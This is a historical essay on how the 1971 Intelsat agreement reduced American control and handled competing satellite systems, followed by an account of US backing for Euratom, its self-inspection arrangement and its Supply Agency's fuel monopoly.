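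The overlap gave the Director General about two years to supervise COMSAT before its contract ran out. Delay had favoured the United States under the interim terms, but under the new treaty COMSAT's right to manage the system expired on a fixed date, whether or not the members had agreed on a successor. Forethought dates the end of the transition to 1979, about 15 years after COMSAT began managing Intelsat.

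COMSAT could still win work from Intelsat after that, and its long experience gave it an advantage. Article XI required the Director General to contract out technical and operational functions "to the maximum extent practicable". Washburn remembered this clause as keeping a role for COMSAT, and he added the company's name to it when he corrected the transcript of his interview. The clause does not name COMSAT, however. It allows the contractors to be of various nationalities, or to be an international corporation owned by Intelsat, so COMSAT had no right to the work.

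### What the United States kept

Because votes were based on use, the United States remained the strongest member of the Board for as long as it was the largest user. Washburn said American negotiators expected their country's use to grow more slowly than everyone else's, so its share of the votes would fall over the years even without a cap.

American manufacturers also benefited from the treaty. European governments had asked for the 1964 rule linking contracts to members' shares, but it had brought their companies little work at first. According to papers the U.S. government prepared for the 1969 conference, foreign firms' share of the work was 0.9 per cent for the second series of satellites and under 7 per cent for the third. They were due to receive 35 per cent as subcontractors on the fourth, which Hughes was to build for about $55 million.

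The increase partly reflected improvements in European industry, but officials admitted that COMSAT had also bent the rule on price and quality to achieve it. They estimated that European participation had added $4.4 million to the cost of the fourth series. Australia, New Zealand, Indonesia and some Latin American countries disliked paying extra to support European industry, since they had no plans to build satellites themselves. On this question they shared an interest with the American companies, which expected to win most contracts awarded on price and quality.

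Article XIII dropped the link between contracts and shares. It required Intelsat to hold open international bidding and award contracts to the bidders offering the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If bids tied, Intelsat was to choose in a way that encouraged worldwide competition. Europe therefore lost its formal claim to a proportionate share of the work at the same time as it gained votes.

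Expertise gained at COMSAT could also remain useful after formal authority had moved. Richard Colino, who had represented the company on the American delegation, was Intelsat's Director General by the time of Washburn's interview in 1985. This one appointment does not prove American control, since the Director General answered to the Board.

### Why the United States accepted less

The 1964 promise explains the timing of the negotiations, and it gave the other members good reason to expect a better deal. It does not explain the terms, because it specified neither a share of the votes nor a date for replacing COMSAT.

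The two-thirds rule at the conference is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because the United States had proposed the rule and could have refused to join the resulting agreement. Without the United States, the agreement would never have reached the required two-thirds of investment shares, and the interim terms would have continued. The rule did allow the other governments to write provisions that the United States opposed, which must have encouraged the Americans to compromise on details.

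European technical progress strengthened the case for a settlement, but Europe still lagged behind the United States. European companies' largest role was as subcontractors to Hughes, partly at the other members' expense. Both sides seem to have had Europe's future capabilities in mind. Forethought reports that in 1964 everyone expected the American lead to narrow, and by the time of the conference several European governments were planning their own communications satellites.

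Forethought also argues that the United States had traded long-term influence for control over the early decisions. By the end of the 1960s the system covered the world using the high-orbit satellites that Washington preferred, and an American company was to build the next series. Other members could not undo those choices by outvoting the United States in 1973. The United States therefore had less to lose by giving up its majority, though that alone does not explain why it did so.

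The explanation that best fits the American papers is that Washington wanted a single global system more than a permanent veto. The U.S. officials who judged the veto unobtainable in November 1968 recorded the argument that keeping it would alienate Europe and Latin America and deter the Soviet bloc from joining. Members could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, so keeping all its votes might have left the United States in control of a smaller system. The veto was also likely to lose its value. Officials felt sure of having more than a third of the votes for only the next three to five years, and under their 1967 plan the United States could not block a decision alone once its share fell below that.

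COMSAT had more to lose than the government, and its leaders were divided. Washburn recalled that COMSAT's chairman, James McCormack, seemed to take the loss of management as a personal defeat. Its chief negotiator, John Johnson, fought hard for the company but moved on once he had lost a point. Washburn believed management as a whole saw the change as inevitable, with membership growing from 69 countries to 79 during the talks. He was speaking 14 years later about a settlement he had helped make, so he may have remembered the company as more willing than it was. The papers from 1968 and 1969 show COMSAT resisting legal personality for Intelsat and the government still trying to keep COMSAT as manager "for the foreseeable future".

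## Intelsat's rule against harmful competing satellite systems

The 1971 agreement kept the American aim of a single global system in its preamble, but Article XIV met the European demand for regional satellites. It let members build or use satellites outside Intelsat, though they usually had to consult Intelsat first. If the satellites would carry international calls or television, members also had to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat.

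### What members had to do

A member's duties under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series depended on what the satellites were for.

| Purpose of the separate system | Paragraph | Whom the member had to approach | What Intelsat examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services | (c) | Board of Governors | Technical compatibility |
| International public services | (d) | Assembly of Parties, through the Board | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm, effect on direct links through Intelsat |
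| Specialized services, domestic or international | (e) | Assembly of Parties, through the Board | Technical compatibility |
| National security only | (g) | Nobody | Nothing |

Public services included telephone calls, telex, data, television programmes relayed between ground stations, and circuits leased for any of these. Specialized services included navigation, weather observation and television broadcast directly to the public. Technical compatibility meant that the new satellites would not interfere with Intelsat's radio signals or planned positions in orbit.

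The duty to consult covered private companies under a member's jurisdiction, and it applied to using another country's satellites as well as launching new ones. In 1987, Israel asked to receive television through Intersputnik, the Soviet-led network. The Board estimated the traffic at 1.15 minutes a day and found it harmless (Hadar 1991, *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*).

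Japan proposed the condition about direct links to prevent a regional system from blocking its users' direct access to the global network, for instance by making them route calls to other continents through it. Intelsat rarely examined this condition closely, and most disputes concerned economic harm.

The United States originally wanted to prohibit any economic harm. Many other governments wanted to prohibit only "substantial" harm, and New Zealand suggested "significant" as a compromise, but nobody defined the term. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), a memorandum written while the talks were under way, listed the meaning of the phrase among the "knotty questions" left to resolve.

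### A finding without a penalty

The Board advised the Assembly, which decided by its usual two-thirds vote whether a system would cause significant harm. The finding was due within six months and took the form of a recommendation. Hadar concludes that these findings did not legally bind members and that the agreement provided no remedy against a member that ignored one.

Under the general sanction in Article XVI, the Assembly could treat a government that failed to meet an obligation as having withdrawn from Intelsat. A government that launched a system without consulting anyone would clearly have breached its obligations, but one that consulted, received an unfavourable finding and went ahead could argue that it had done what Article XIV required.

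Its opponents could have replied that Article XIV also required members to act consistently with the preamble and its aim of a single system. But Intelsat would have lost the traffic and capital of any member it expelled, so the threat of expulsion was weakest against the largest users. The same would be true in an AI consortium that forbade its members to build rival models.

### Symphonie and the American rocket monopoly

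Intelsat's rule carried no penalty, but in the early 1970s the United States could impose one because other Western countries depended on its rockets to launch communications satellites into high orbit. The Franco-German satellite project Symphonie showed how much this dependence mattered.

France and West Germany merged their national satellite projects into Symphonie in June 1967. They planned two satellites, each able to relay two television channels or several hundred telephone channels across Europe, Africa and parts of the Americas. According to the CIA, they presented the project as purely experimental, hoping this would qualify it for American technical help. Within months they were saying unofficially that they saw it as the first stage of a working system. By 1969 France was asking how the United States would react if Symphonie carried traffic between African countries and fed some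 of it into Intelsat.

American officials had reason to worry about such a system, because Intelsat had to cover its costs and a regional competitor subsidised by governments could take its traffic. A directive that President Johnson approved in 1965 already barred American help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellite systems. It also required written assurances that recipients would use any help in accordance with Intelsat's rules.

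President Nixon tied launches more explicitly to Article XIV in October 1972. The United States would launch separate systems that Intelsat had endorsed, but it reserved the right to refuse those that neither Intelsat nor the American delegation supported. Intelsat's findings were only advisory under the treaty, but under this policy they could determine whether a satellite was launched.

Symphonie's sponsors had intended to use a European rocket, Europa II, but it failed on its only flight, in November 1971. They turned to NASA, which launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA's contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use. Intelsat's Board had decided that experimental satellites needed no consultation under Article XIV and that their owners could consult later if they wanted to carry commercial traffic,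 but NASA's contract barred Symphonie from carrying it.

These restrictions strengthened the French case for a European launcher. British ministers had argued since 1966 that buying American launches would be cheaper, but this made sense only if the Americans would launch any satellite Europe wanted. In July 1973, European governments approved the rocket that became Ariane. Since this was well before Symphonie flew, the general American policy probably influenced them more than the terms of one contract. France had also wanted an independent rocket for years, for reasons beyond Intelsat. Once Ariane was in service, the United States could no longer enforce Article XIV by withholding a launch.

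### How Intelsat calculated harm

The Board adopted a method for judging harm in 1973 and revised it in 1977. A member proposing a separate system had to say when it would start, how long it would run, which countries would use it and what traffic it would carry. Intelsat's staff then estimated how much of that traffic Intelsat would otherwise have carried, and how losing it would affect costs, charges and other members' investments. Because each member's investment share was based on its use of Intelsat, a member that moved its traffic elsewhere left the others to provide more of the capital.

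Arabsat is a good example. In 1980 Intelsat examined this plan by 16 Arab states to carry telephone calls, data and television between and within their countries. Hadar gives enough figures to follow the calculation:

1. The staff first set aside traffic that would have gone by cable or other ground links if Arabsat did not exist. The Arab governments gave assurances that such links existed, and a larger regional ground network was due for completion in 1983.
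2. The remaining traffic, which Intelsat would have carried, came to 219 half-circuits in 1983 and 467 in 1989. This was 0.28 per cent of all the traffic in Intelsat's forecasts for those seven years.
3. The staff put the lost revenue at $9 million out of an expected $3,300 million, or 0.27 per cent.

If Intelsat's costs stayed the same, it could have recovered this money by raising everyone's charges by less than 0.3 per cent. The Board advised that the harm was not significant.

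The first step affected the result most, because traffic that would otherwise have used ground links did not count as a loss to Intelsat, however much of it the new satellites carried. The applicants supplied much of the information about those links and had an obvious interest in the result.

The same reasoning helped Eutelsat, the satellite organisation of the European telephone administrations. In 1979 it described its planned system as a subsidised addition to Europe's dense ground network. Intelsat expected to lose only about $0.5 million of television revenue in 1983 and raised no objection. In 1982 Eutelsat wanted to add business services and use spare capacity for television. Intelsat's Director General warned that the system now looked commercially viable on its own, and declined to support a finding that the expansion was harmless. The Assembly approved the expansion anyway, under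 what Hadar describes as strong pressure from European governments.

Indonesia built its Palapa satellites for domestic use, then offered capacity to Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Intelsat's engineers needed several meetings with Indonesian officials to settle how the two systems could avoid interfering with each other. The economic assessment was easier, because the international traffic would start or end in remote places and little of it would have used Intelsat.

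When Algeria asked to use Intersputnik in 1980, the Director General pointed out that if Intelsat judged each system separately, several losses might each look acceptably small but together cause serious damage. Consultants whom Intelsat hired in 1984 found that the Assembly had no consistent definition of significant harm, and they could not suggest a single threshold that would protect Intelsat in every case.

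### The American change of policy

The systems approved until then had mostly served one country or region. In March 1983 an American company, Orion, applied to US regulators for permission to run a private satellite service across the North Atlantic, Intelsat's busiest market. Several other companies followed, including PanAmSat, which proposed to serve Latin America.

Some applicants tried to avoid the harm test by arguing that selling or leasing capacity to private customers was not a public service, or was a specialized one. Intelsat could then have examined only technical compatibility. The State Department's legal adviser rejected both arguments. The treaty's definition of public services included leased circuits.

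On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest". The government attached two main conditions. Their operators could sell or lease capacity for private networks, but not connect it to the public telephone network except in emergencies. At least one foreign authority also had to approve each system and join the United States in consulting Intelsat. A government policy paper the following February estimated that these limits would shield about 86 per cent of Intelsat's revenue from direct competition.

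In August 1985 Congress went further and set out what would happen if Intelsat objected. If the Assembly made an unfavourable finding, the President could still decide that going ahead was in the national interest, and Congress would then have 60 days to respond. The United States had once wanted to prohibit any economic harm to Intelsat, but it now had a legal procedure for overriding a finding of significant harm.

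Hadar attributes the change partly to the United States' declining control over Intelsat, and also to new technology and growing demand. American regulators had favoured competition between domestic satellites since the early 1970s, so extending it abroad followed naturally. COMSAT opposed the newcomers because it still had its investment to protect. Its interests again differed from the government's, as they had during the negotiations of 1969 to 1971.

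### Cheap calls for poor countries, or a protected monopoly?

Opponents of the private systems argued that competition would harm poor countries. Article V required Intelsat to charge the same rate for a given type of service on every route. A busy link between New York and London cost less per call than a link to a small country with little traffic. Many people therefore believed that the uniform rate made users of busy routes subsidise users of the others.

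A private company could serve only the busy routes and undercut Intelsat, which could not cut its price on those routes alone. If Intelsat lost that traffic, it would have to spread its costs over fewer users, many of them in countries that relied on it as their main link to the outside world. The State Department received 51 protest letters from 41 countries.

But many of the protests came from rich European countries, whose telephone administrations had their own business to protect. These administrations owned Eutelsat and had no stake in the American companies. European governments had demanded the right to compete with Intelsat, yet Eutelsat's founding convention copied Intelsat's test of significant economic harm for members that set up competing satellites.

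Supporters of the private companies said new systems would lower prices and attract customers Intelsat served poorly, such as large firms that wanted private data networks. They also thought Intelsat was mature enough to survive competition. Intelsat and COMSAT replied that they knew of no unmet demand. Both sides were predicting a market that did not yet exist, and both had money at stake.

The averaging rule was also less fixed than Intelsat's lawyers suggested. In 1985 Cameroon and Tanzania proposed amending it so that Intelsat could price more flexibly against its competitors. Their proposal counts against the claim that poor countries cared mainly about uniform prices. The Assembly postponed the amendment, and Intelsat instead created new types of service with their own rates, which Article V already allowed.

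Competition posed a real risk to poor countries, but the losses Intelsat itself predicted in the 1980s were too small to make their calls dramatically more expensive. Those predictions, however, assumed that the private companies would stay out of the public telephone network. The evidence that Intelsat was inefficient is mostly indirect. After 1985 it moved towards new services and more flexible prices, which suggests that it had room to improve and that competition gave it a reason to.

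### PanAmSat and the weakening of the test

PanAmSat depended on foreign ground stations, as COMSAT had in the 1960s, so it needed a foreign partner more urgently than a favourable finding. Intelsat's Signatories understood this, and in April 1984 they had urged one another not to make arrangements with private systems. A united refusal would have kept the American companies out whatever the treaty allowed, but Peru agreed to work with PanAmSat.

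In February 1987 the Board assessed PanAmSat's plan to use five transponders, the relay units on a satellite, for video, data and private lines between the United States and Peru. It accepted that Intelsat would otherwise have carried the traffic. The Board still found no significant harm, although Intelsat's loss could reach 0.9 per cent of the revenue it needed between 1987 and 1992, over three times the share estimated for Arabsat.

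About 20 more members had cleared their own use of PanAmSat by late 1990. The estimates in the early consultations had assumed full transponders, so the United States could argue that adding countries would not raise the maximum loss. PanAmSat's first satellite reached orbit in June 1988, about a year later than Hadar states. It flew on the first Ariane 4, a descendant of the rocket Europe had developed partly to escape American conditions on launches.

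Intelsat then accepted a much larger loss. In 1987 Luxembourg and Britain consulted it about Astra, a private television satellite. The staff estimated that Astra would take 3.1 per cent of Intelsat's expected revenue from 1989 to 1993, including over a quarter of its television revenue. Separate systems already approved accounted for another 3.6 per cent, for a total of 6.7 per cent. Intelsat would have had to raise charges by about 7 per cent to recover that much from its remaining users if costs stayed the same. The Director General nevertheless judged the harm insignificant, citing an earlier study that suggested tolerating losses of up to 5 per cent from one system and 10 per cent from all systems combined.

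In June 1989, the Board found that Orion's plan to use 33 standard-size transponders between the United States and Britain would cause significant economic harm. Both governments disagreed. Intelsat completed 388 consultations of all kinds during the 1980s, and Hadar identifies Orion's as the only one that led to an unfavorable finding on economic harm.

The finding had little lasting effect. In 1990 the Assembly exempted systems from harm assessment if they had no connection to the public telephone network and used no more than 30 transponders of that size for international services. That limit was only three transponders below the number the Board had called harmful a year earlier. Systems connected to the public network still needed an assessment, but the Board could handle it alone if they carried no more than 100 standard digital telephone circuits. Orion launched its first satellite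 in 1994.

### Cables, privatization and sale

Article XIV did not apply to undersea cables, which became Intelsat's most serious competition on busy routes. In December 1988 AT&T and its foreign partners completed TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable. Hadar puts its capacity at 44,000 voice circuits, more than 180 times that of Early Bird. AT&T was the largest American user of Intelsat, so it could move its own calls to a cable it partly owned. American regulators had required AT&T to divide its traffic between cables and satellites, but they dropped that rule in 1988.

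In July 2001 Intelsat's members transferred its satellites and business to a private company and took shares in that company. A small intergovernmental organisation remained to oversee the company's public-service commitments, including service to poor and remote countries. The company bought its old challenger PanAmSat in 2006. On 17 July 2025 SES, the Luxembourg company that had launched Astra, completed its purchase of Intelsat for $3.1 billion.

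## Why the United States backed Euratom

The United States bargained over Intelsat as its largest member. It never joined Euratom, but it played a large part in negotiating it because it could offer the six founders enriched uranium, reactor designs and loans. It backed Euratom mainly for political reasons. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to tie West Germany's nuclear industry to its neighbours' before that industry had developed far.

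### Tying West Germany to the West

West Germany could do almost no nuclear work until 1955, when it gained sovereignty and joined NATO. As part of that settlement, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make atomic weapons on West German territory. Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, doubts that the promise was a solid guarantee. Adenauer had qualified it by citing the legal doctrine that promises may lapse when circumstances change, and it did not cover weapons made in another country.

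Dulles worried even more about West Germany drifting away from its allies. In December 1955 he told the British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, that the wish for reunification might lead the country to become neutral or move closer to Moscow. He wanted to tie it into so many Western institutions that either course would become unthinkable. Eisenhower had a broader aim. He had told his National Security Council that November that a united Western Europe would become a third great power and attract the Soviet satellites, and that the United States could then "sit back and relax somewhat".

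Dulles (1956) argued in *Memorandum from John Foster Dulles to Dwight D. Eisenhower* that a nuclear body with real authority would serve this aim and make military uses easier to control. Britain preferred looser cooperation through the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation because it left members' sovereignty intact, and Dulles opposed it for that reason. He also wanted the six to finish Euratom before the Common Market, the customs union they were negotiating at the same time, because his officials expected the customs union to take years.

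American officials mostly supported Euratom in private. Dulles had threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if France rejected a planned European army, and in August 1954 the French parliament rejected it anyway. Jean Monnet, the French official campaigning for Euratom across the six countries, repeatedly advised the Americans to keep their support quiet.

The United States also had a commercial motive. Energy cost about twice as much in Western Europe as in the United States, so nuclear power could compete there sooner. A progress report attached to the 1958 *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* noted that building some intermediate reactor designs abroad would advance American development at the lowest cost to the government. Skogmar finds that commercial aims mattered little until the negotiators had settled the political questions.

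### Fuel as a bargaining tool

In February 1956 Eisenhower offered 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for reactors abroad. He did not say how much would go to Euratom and how much to countries that had their own agreements with the United States. Dulles told American embassies in March, and again in May, that a truly integrated community could expect "substantially greater resources" than its members would get separately. His one condition was that Euratom control its fuel as completely as if it owned it.

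Historians differ on how hard Washington pressed individual countries. Krige (2008) argues in *The Peaceful Atom as Political Weapon* that the State Department withheld enriched uranium for as long as possible from countries that wanted it under separate agreements. But Dulles opposed suspending negotiations on those agreements, and Skogmar records that the United States concluded agreements with both France and West Germany in June 1956. The two accounts are compatible if the separate agreements were modest, and Dulles described them as meeting only immediate and limited needs. Continuing the negotiations also carried an implied threat that if a country blocked Euratom, Washington might deal with its neighbour instead.

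The threat worked better on Bonn than on Paris. West German industry wanted to deal directly with the Americans and the British, as did the minister for atomic energy, Franz-Josef Strauss, who admitted in private that he also wanted to keep a German bomb possible. In Washington in May 1956, Strauss asked for a separate deal, and Dulles responded by arguing for Euratom. *Between Pax Americana an Pact Atomica*, a study of German-American relations during the talks, rates American influence on the West German position as indirect but crucial. France had less to fear because Washington plainly wanted the treaty too much to abandon it for a separate deal with Bonn.

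The table compares the American position before formal negotiations opened with what the six agreed in 1957.

| Issue | American position, May 1956 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of body | Six states under a common authority | Achieved |
| Common Market | Finish Euratom first, with no link between the two | Both treaties signed on the same day |
| Fuel | Control equivalent to ownership, and no buying outside Euratom | Community ownership, but exceptions to the purchasing monopoly |
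| Enrichment | Sell Europe the uranium and keep the technology | No Euratom plant, but France started its own |
| French weapons | Quiet support for a moratorium | France free to develop a bomb, with its defence sector exempt from inspection |

### The European enrichment plant

France most wanted Euratom to build a shared enrichment plant, which could supply both reactors and weapons. French officials thought such a plant was too expensive for one country. The main enrichment method then, gaseous diffusion, pumped uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. It needed so much power that the American plants used about 12 per cent of all the electricity produced in the United States in 1956. France had asked Britain for the technology in late 1954, but Britain refused after the Americans objected.

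In December 1955 the State Department's European office proposed giving the six the know-how and part of the money for a plant, in return for safeguards on everything it produced. The office argued that no other American offer would fundamentally influence Europe's nuclear development. Dulles's adviser on atomic energy disagreed. He wrote that American uranium would be much cheaper because the weapons programme was paying for the American plants, and that a European plant would mean "making the Europeans independent of us".

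The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American plants, opposed any transfer of the technology when its representatives met Dulles and his officials in January 1956. One commissioner, Willard Libby, said that the British plant did not work and that the United States effectively had a monopoly. The participants left the question to a study the AEC had already begun. Without waiting for it, Eisenhower offered uranium on 22 February, implying that the United States would export the fuel and keep the technology. The study, finished in April, did not propose exporting the technology either.

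In November 1956 the AEC published export prices equal to those American customers paid. Some Europeans suspected that this was dumping and that prices would rise once they depended on the supply. The prices did reflect an advantage that no new European plant could match, since the American military budget had already paid for the American plants. Early in 1957 three experts whom the six had appointed to plan a nuclear power programme advised against building a European plant for the time being. American diplomats had warned Monnet and his colleagues not to raise the subject.

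The plan failed only partly because of price. Skogmar notes that West Germany was unwilling to pay for a plant while France, but not West Germany, kept the right to make bombs. By the end of the negotiations, only France still supported the project. Cheap American fuel had helped to put off the partners who wanted electricity, but France also wanted weapons. It went ahead alone, and a pilot plant at Saclay began operating in the last week of December 1957, days before Euratom came into being. West Germany and the Netherlands did not take up joint enrichment until the Almelo treaty.

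### How the treaty left room for a French bomb

France began secret studies for a bomb at the end of 1954 and set aside secret funds in May 1955, the month before the six foreign ministers opened the talks that led to Euratom. Monnet wanted every member to renounce nuclear weapons. American officials privately agreed, but their ambassador in Paris warned that any sign of American support for a ban would ensure the treaty's defeat in France.

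The French government would accept Euratom only if French weapons research stayed free of Euratom's supervision, according to CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration. Many French politicians also hoped that sharing the cost of civil nuclear work among the six would leave France more money for its military programme. When the joint enrichment plan failed, France had to pay for enrichment, the most expensive item, itself.

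In the spring of 1956 Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who led the negotiations, proposed a compromise. No member would test a bomb for five years, after which Euratom would vote on whether members could make weapons. The French government told its parliament that this meant only a delay in testing, which would not set France back because it would have no bomb ready to test before then. The deputies backed Euratom by 332 votes to 181.

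Adenauer gave up more that November, when he met the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, in Paris at the height of the Suez crisis. He accepted that France could do the research it needed to explode a bomb within four years. The negotiators later exempted members' defence sectors from inspection, in what became Article 84. France was the only member with a weapons programme, so Euratom could inspect the whole West German nuclear industry but only those French activities that the French government classed as civil.

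West Germany remained interested in nuclear weapons after Adenauer's concession. In 1957 and 1958 it held talks with France and Italy on developing them together. A joint programme might have removed West Germany's objection to paying for an enrichment plant. Work done in France would arguably not have broken Adenauer's promise, which concerned manufacture on West German soil. Charles de Gaulle stopped the talks after returning to power in 1958.

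### The 1958 agreement

Soon after Euratom began work, the United States delivered the better terms it had promised. Under Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), signed on 8 November, the six member states would build power stations of American design totalling about one million kilowatts. The stations were to be running by the end of 1963, although two reactors could take until the end of 1965. Eisenhower (1958), in *Message from President Dwight D. Eisenhower to Congress*, expected about six reactors.

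The two sides estimated construction costs at no more than $350 million. The United States would lend up to $135 million of this, and European utilities and investors would provide the rest. Each side would also contribute about $50 million to the first five years of a ten-year research programme on the same types of reactor.

The AEC agreed to sell Euratom up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235, some of it on credit. Japan's agreement with Washington, negotiated at about the same time, allowed 2,700 kilograms over ten years. Euratom received better terms on quantity, credit and guarantees, but no special price for the uranium.

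The guarantees dealt with fuel costs, which utilities found hardest to predict. Nuclear stations were expensive to build, and their owners were counting on cheap fuel to offset that. But there was little experience to show what fuel elements, the sealed assemblies that hold the uranium, would cost to make or how long they would last in a reactor. Where commercial suppliers did not offer equally good terms, the AEC would guarantee a maximum price for making the elements and a minimum performance inside the reactor. If the elements failed early, the AEC would adjust the charges for making, transporting and reprocessing them. If they lasted longer than guaranteed, it would share in the savings until it had recovered its costs. The guarantees ran for up to ten years of operation, and American officials put their maximum cost at $90 million.

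Demand for the reactors was very weak. *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for a congressional hearing in June 1960, reported that the first invitation had produced one firm proposal, the SENN project in Italy. The AEC closed the 1963 phase with that project alone. Since the agreement allowed only two more reactors for 1965, the programme could produce three at most, half the number Eisenhower had mentioned to Congress. Officials blamed a complete change in the energy situation since the Suez crisis, which had removed the urgency. National nuclear agencies were also competing with Euratom for money, and the guarantees could not persuade utilities to build power stations they no longer needed.

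### Letting Euratom inspect itself

American nuclear agreements normally gave American inspectors the right to check how a country used the material. The 1958 agreement gave this job to Euratom. According to Skogmar, this was the only time the United States accepted self-inspection for its nuclear exports. The term "self-inspection" applies more to the six member states as a group than to any one of them, because West German plants, for example, had to answer to Community inspectors, not just to their own government.

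Under its agreement with the United States, Euratom had to approve the design of equipment, require operating records, store any special nuclear material not in use and give its inspectors access at all times. It also guaranteed that American material, and anything produced from it, would serve no military purpose. This guarantee was stricter than the Euratom treaty, so France could not use American fuel for its weapons programme. The United States could consult Euratom about the system and visit, and it could end the programme if the inspections fell short.

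In May 1958, Dulles defended the arrangement to the head of the AEC in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to the Chairman*. Two months of talks had persuaded him that Euratom would break off negotiations if the United States insisted on sending its own inspectors. He accepted that the new Community needed equal status and could not take outside inspection before the major powers did. The six member states also objected to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded the year before, arguing that its teams would include Soviet and East European staff.

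State Department officials gave a more practical reason in their 1960 briefing. The inspection rights that the United States gave up had "very little validity in fact", they wrote, because it was unable or unwilling to do the policing.

Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, thought the Agency should safeguard the material, rather than Euratom. He feared that other regions would also demand to inspect themselves. Dulles had seen this possibility as an advantage in January 1956, when he told Eisenhower that Euratom could set a precedent for regional bodies elsewhere. Cole obtained some concessions. The IAEA got the first option to buy any surplus plutonium and other special material from the programme. Euratom also agreed to consult the Agency on keeping their systems compatible, and to discuss with the United States transferring inspections to the Agency if it set up its own system.

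That last promise shows that the IAEA could have done little in 1958, so it lost little immediately. Cole's objection was stronger in the long term. American officials expected Western Europe to be a major area of early nuclear growth, and without it the IAEA would have fewer plants to inspect as it built up its inspectorate. The IAEA would also have more trouble persuading other countries to accept inspection when Washington's closest allies had refused. Robert McKinney, a former American representative to the IAEA, also believed that support for Euratom had undermined the agency.

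Regional and international inspection can coexist, however. By 1967 Senator John Pastore was calling for both, in a remark quoted in *Can the Euratom Treaty Inspire the Middle East?* (Mallard 2016). Mallard proposes a body for the southern Mediterranean, modelled on Euratom, that would inspect nuclear material in cooperation with the IAEA.

### Did Euratom prevent any bombs?

France tested a bomb in 1960, while West Germany and Italy never built one. The treaty excluded Euratom's inspectors from the French weapons programme by design, so the French test was not a failure on their part. The United States could have made equal inspection of all members a condition of its help, but Skogmar thinks France would most probably have rejected the treaty, which would have left West Germany without Euratom inspectors as well.

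Skogmar concludes that, for West Germany, Euratom's main purpose in the long run became checking that the country kept Adenauer's promise. Euratom served this purpose for more than a decade, until West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. But West Germany had other reasons not to build a bomb. The United States had deployed large numbers of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe and kept a veto over their use, and NATO membership gave West Germany American protection that a national bomb might have put at risk. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can explain West Germany's restraint only in the later period, since the treaty did not exist during Euratom's first decade.

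All these explanations have trouble accounting for the three-way talks of 1957–1958. By 1958 West Germany had made its promise, joined NATO and ratified the Euratom treaty, yet its government was still discussing joint weapons work. France ended the talks. After that, a West German bomb would have required a national programme. Such a programme would have broken Adenauer's promise if it operated at home, and it would have had to get its material past Euratom's inspectors. Inspection probably contributed most at this point, by making a secret programme riskier, but it cannot explain why West Germany decided not to start an open one. The evidence on Italy is thinner. Italy took part in the same talks and came under the same inspectors, but the American papers that Skogmar quotes focus on French and German weapons and show little worry about an Italian bomb.

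## Euratom's Supply Agency and its legal monopoly on nuclear fuel

Euratom's inspectors checked what users did with nuclear material, while its Supply Agency was supposed to decide who could buy the material and on what terms. The treaty gave the Agency a monopoly on supplying uranium, thorium and plutonium in the six member states. But from the day it opened in June 1960, its own rules let buyers of natural uranium negotiate for themselves.

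France had been a leading supporter of the monopoly in 1956, but within ten years it was refusing to follow the rules. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France had mainly wanted to stop West Germany from developing an independent atomic industry and to secure plenty of cheap fissile material for French plants.

### The monopoly on paper

Chapter VI of the treaty is based on equal access to supplies, so no user may obtain a privileged position. The Agency enforces this through its right of option and its exclusive right to conclude contracts. Producers must offer the Agency their output before they use, transfer or store it, and a utility normally cannot legally buy uranium without the Agency's involvement, even from abroad.

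Article 60 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* sets out how the Agency should match buyers with sellers:

1. Users tell the Agency how much they need, from where, for what purpose and at what price. Producers tell it what they can offer.
2. The Agency informs all users of the offers and the total demand, and sets a deadline for orders.
3. It announces the terms on which it can fill the orders. If there is too little material, it divides what there is in proportion to the orders.

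This process was also meant to set prices. The Council, where the member governments vote, could fix them directly only by unanimous agreement.

The Agency has little independence from the Commission, which issues directives to it, can veto its decisions and appoints its Director General. A company that objects to one of the Agency's supply decisions can appeal to the Commission, which must rule within a month.

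The Community owns special fissile materials, but their holders keep almost all the practical benefits of ownership. The Agency's right of option had to fit with this arrangement. When the Agency exercises its option on plutonium or enriched uranium, it acquires only the right to use and consume the material, because the Community already has title. When it exercises its option on ores or natural uranium, it acquires full ownership. Producers can still keep fissile material for their own needs, and the Community gets no title to material that a foreign customer sends in for processing and then takes back.

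The treaty also limits the monopoly in two ways. Article 66 lets users buy directly from abroad for a year, with possible extensions, if the Commission finds that the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time or can do so only at excessive prices. Article 75 exempts processing, so a utility that sends its own uranium to a plant and gets it back afterwards has to notify the Agency but can conclude the contract itself. The Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that enrichment counts as processing (Times Higher Education, *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty*, 2006).

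### Why buyers took over the negotiations

The six governments wrote these rules before they had any experience of a commercial uranium market. They expected a shortage, but according to Brush's *Permanence of Powers*, the supply proved far larger than expected. Buyers could easily find uranium, so they didn't need an agency to ration it.

The Agency's rules of 5 May 1960 created a simplified procedure for natural uranium and thorium. Users chose a supplier, negotiated the contract themselves subject to the Agency's general conditions, and submitted it to the Agency. The contract took effect as if the Agency had concluded it, unless the Agency objected within eight days. Contracts that users did not submit were void.

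France and the Commission later disagreed about how much power this left the Agency, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) records their arguments. France said the Agency had never used its power to reject contracts and had admitted in November 1960 that the new rules were mainly a way to avoid balancing supply and demand. The Commission replied that the Agency still saw every contract and could object. Both points could be true, but if the Agency never objected, buyers would have had little reason to worry that it might.

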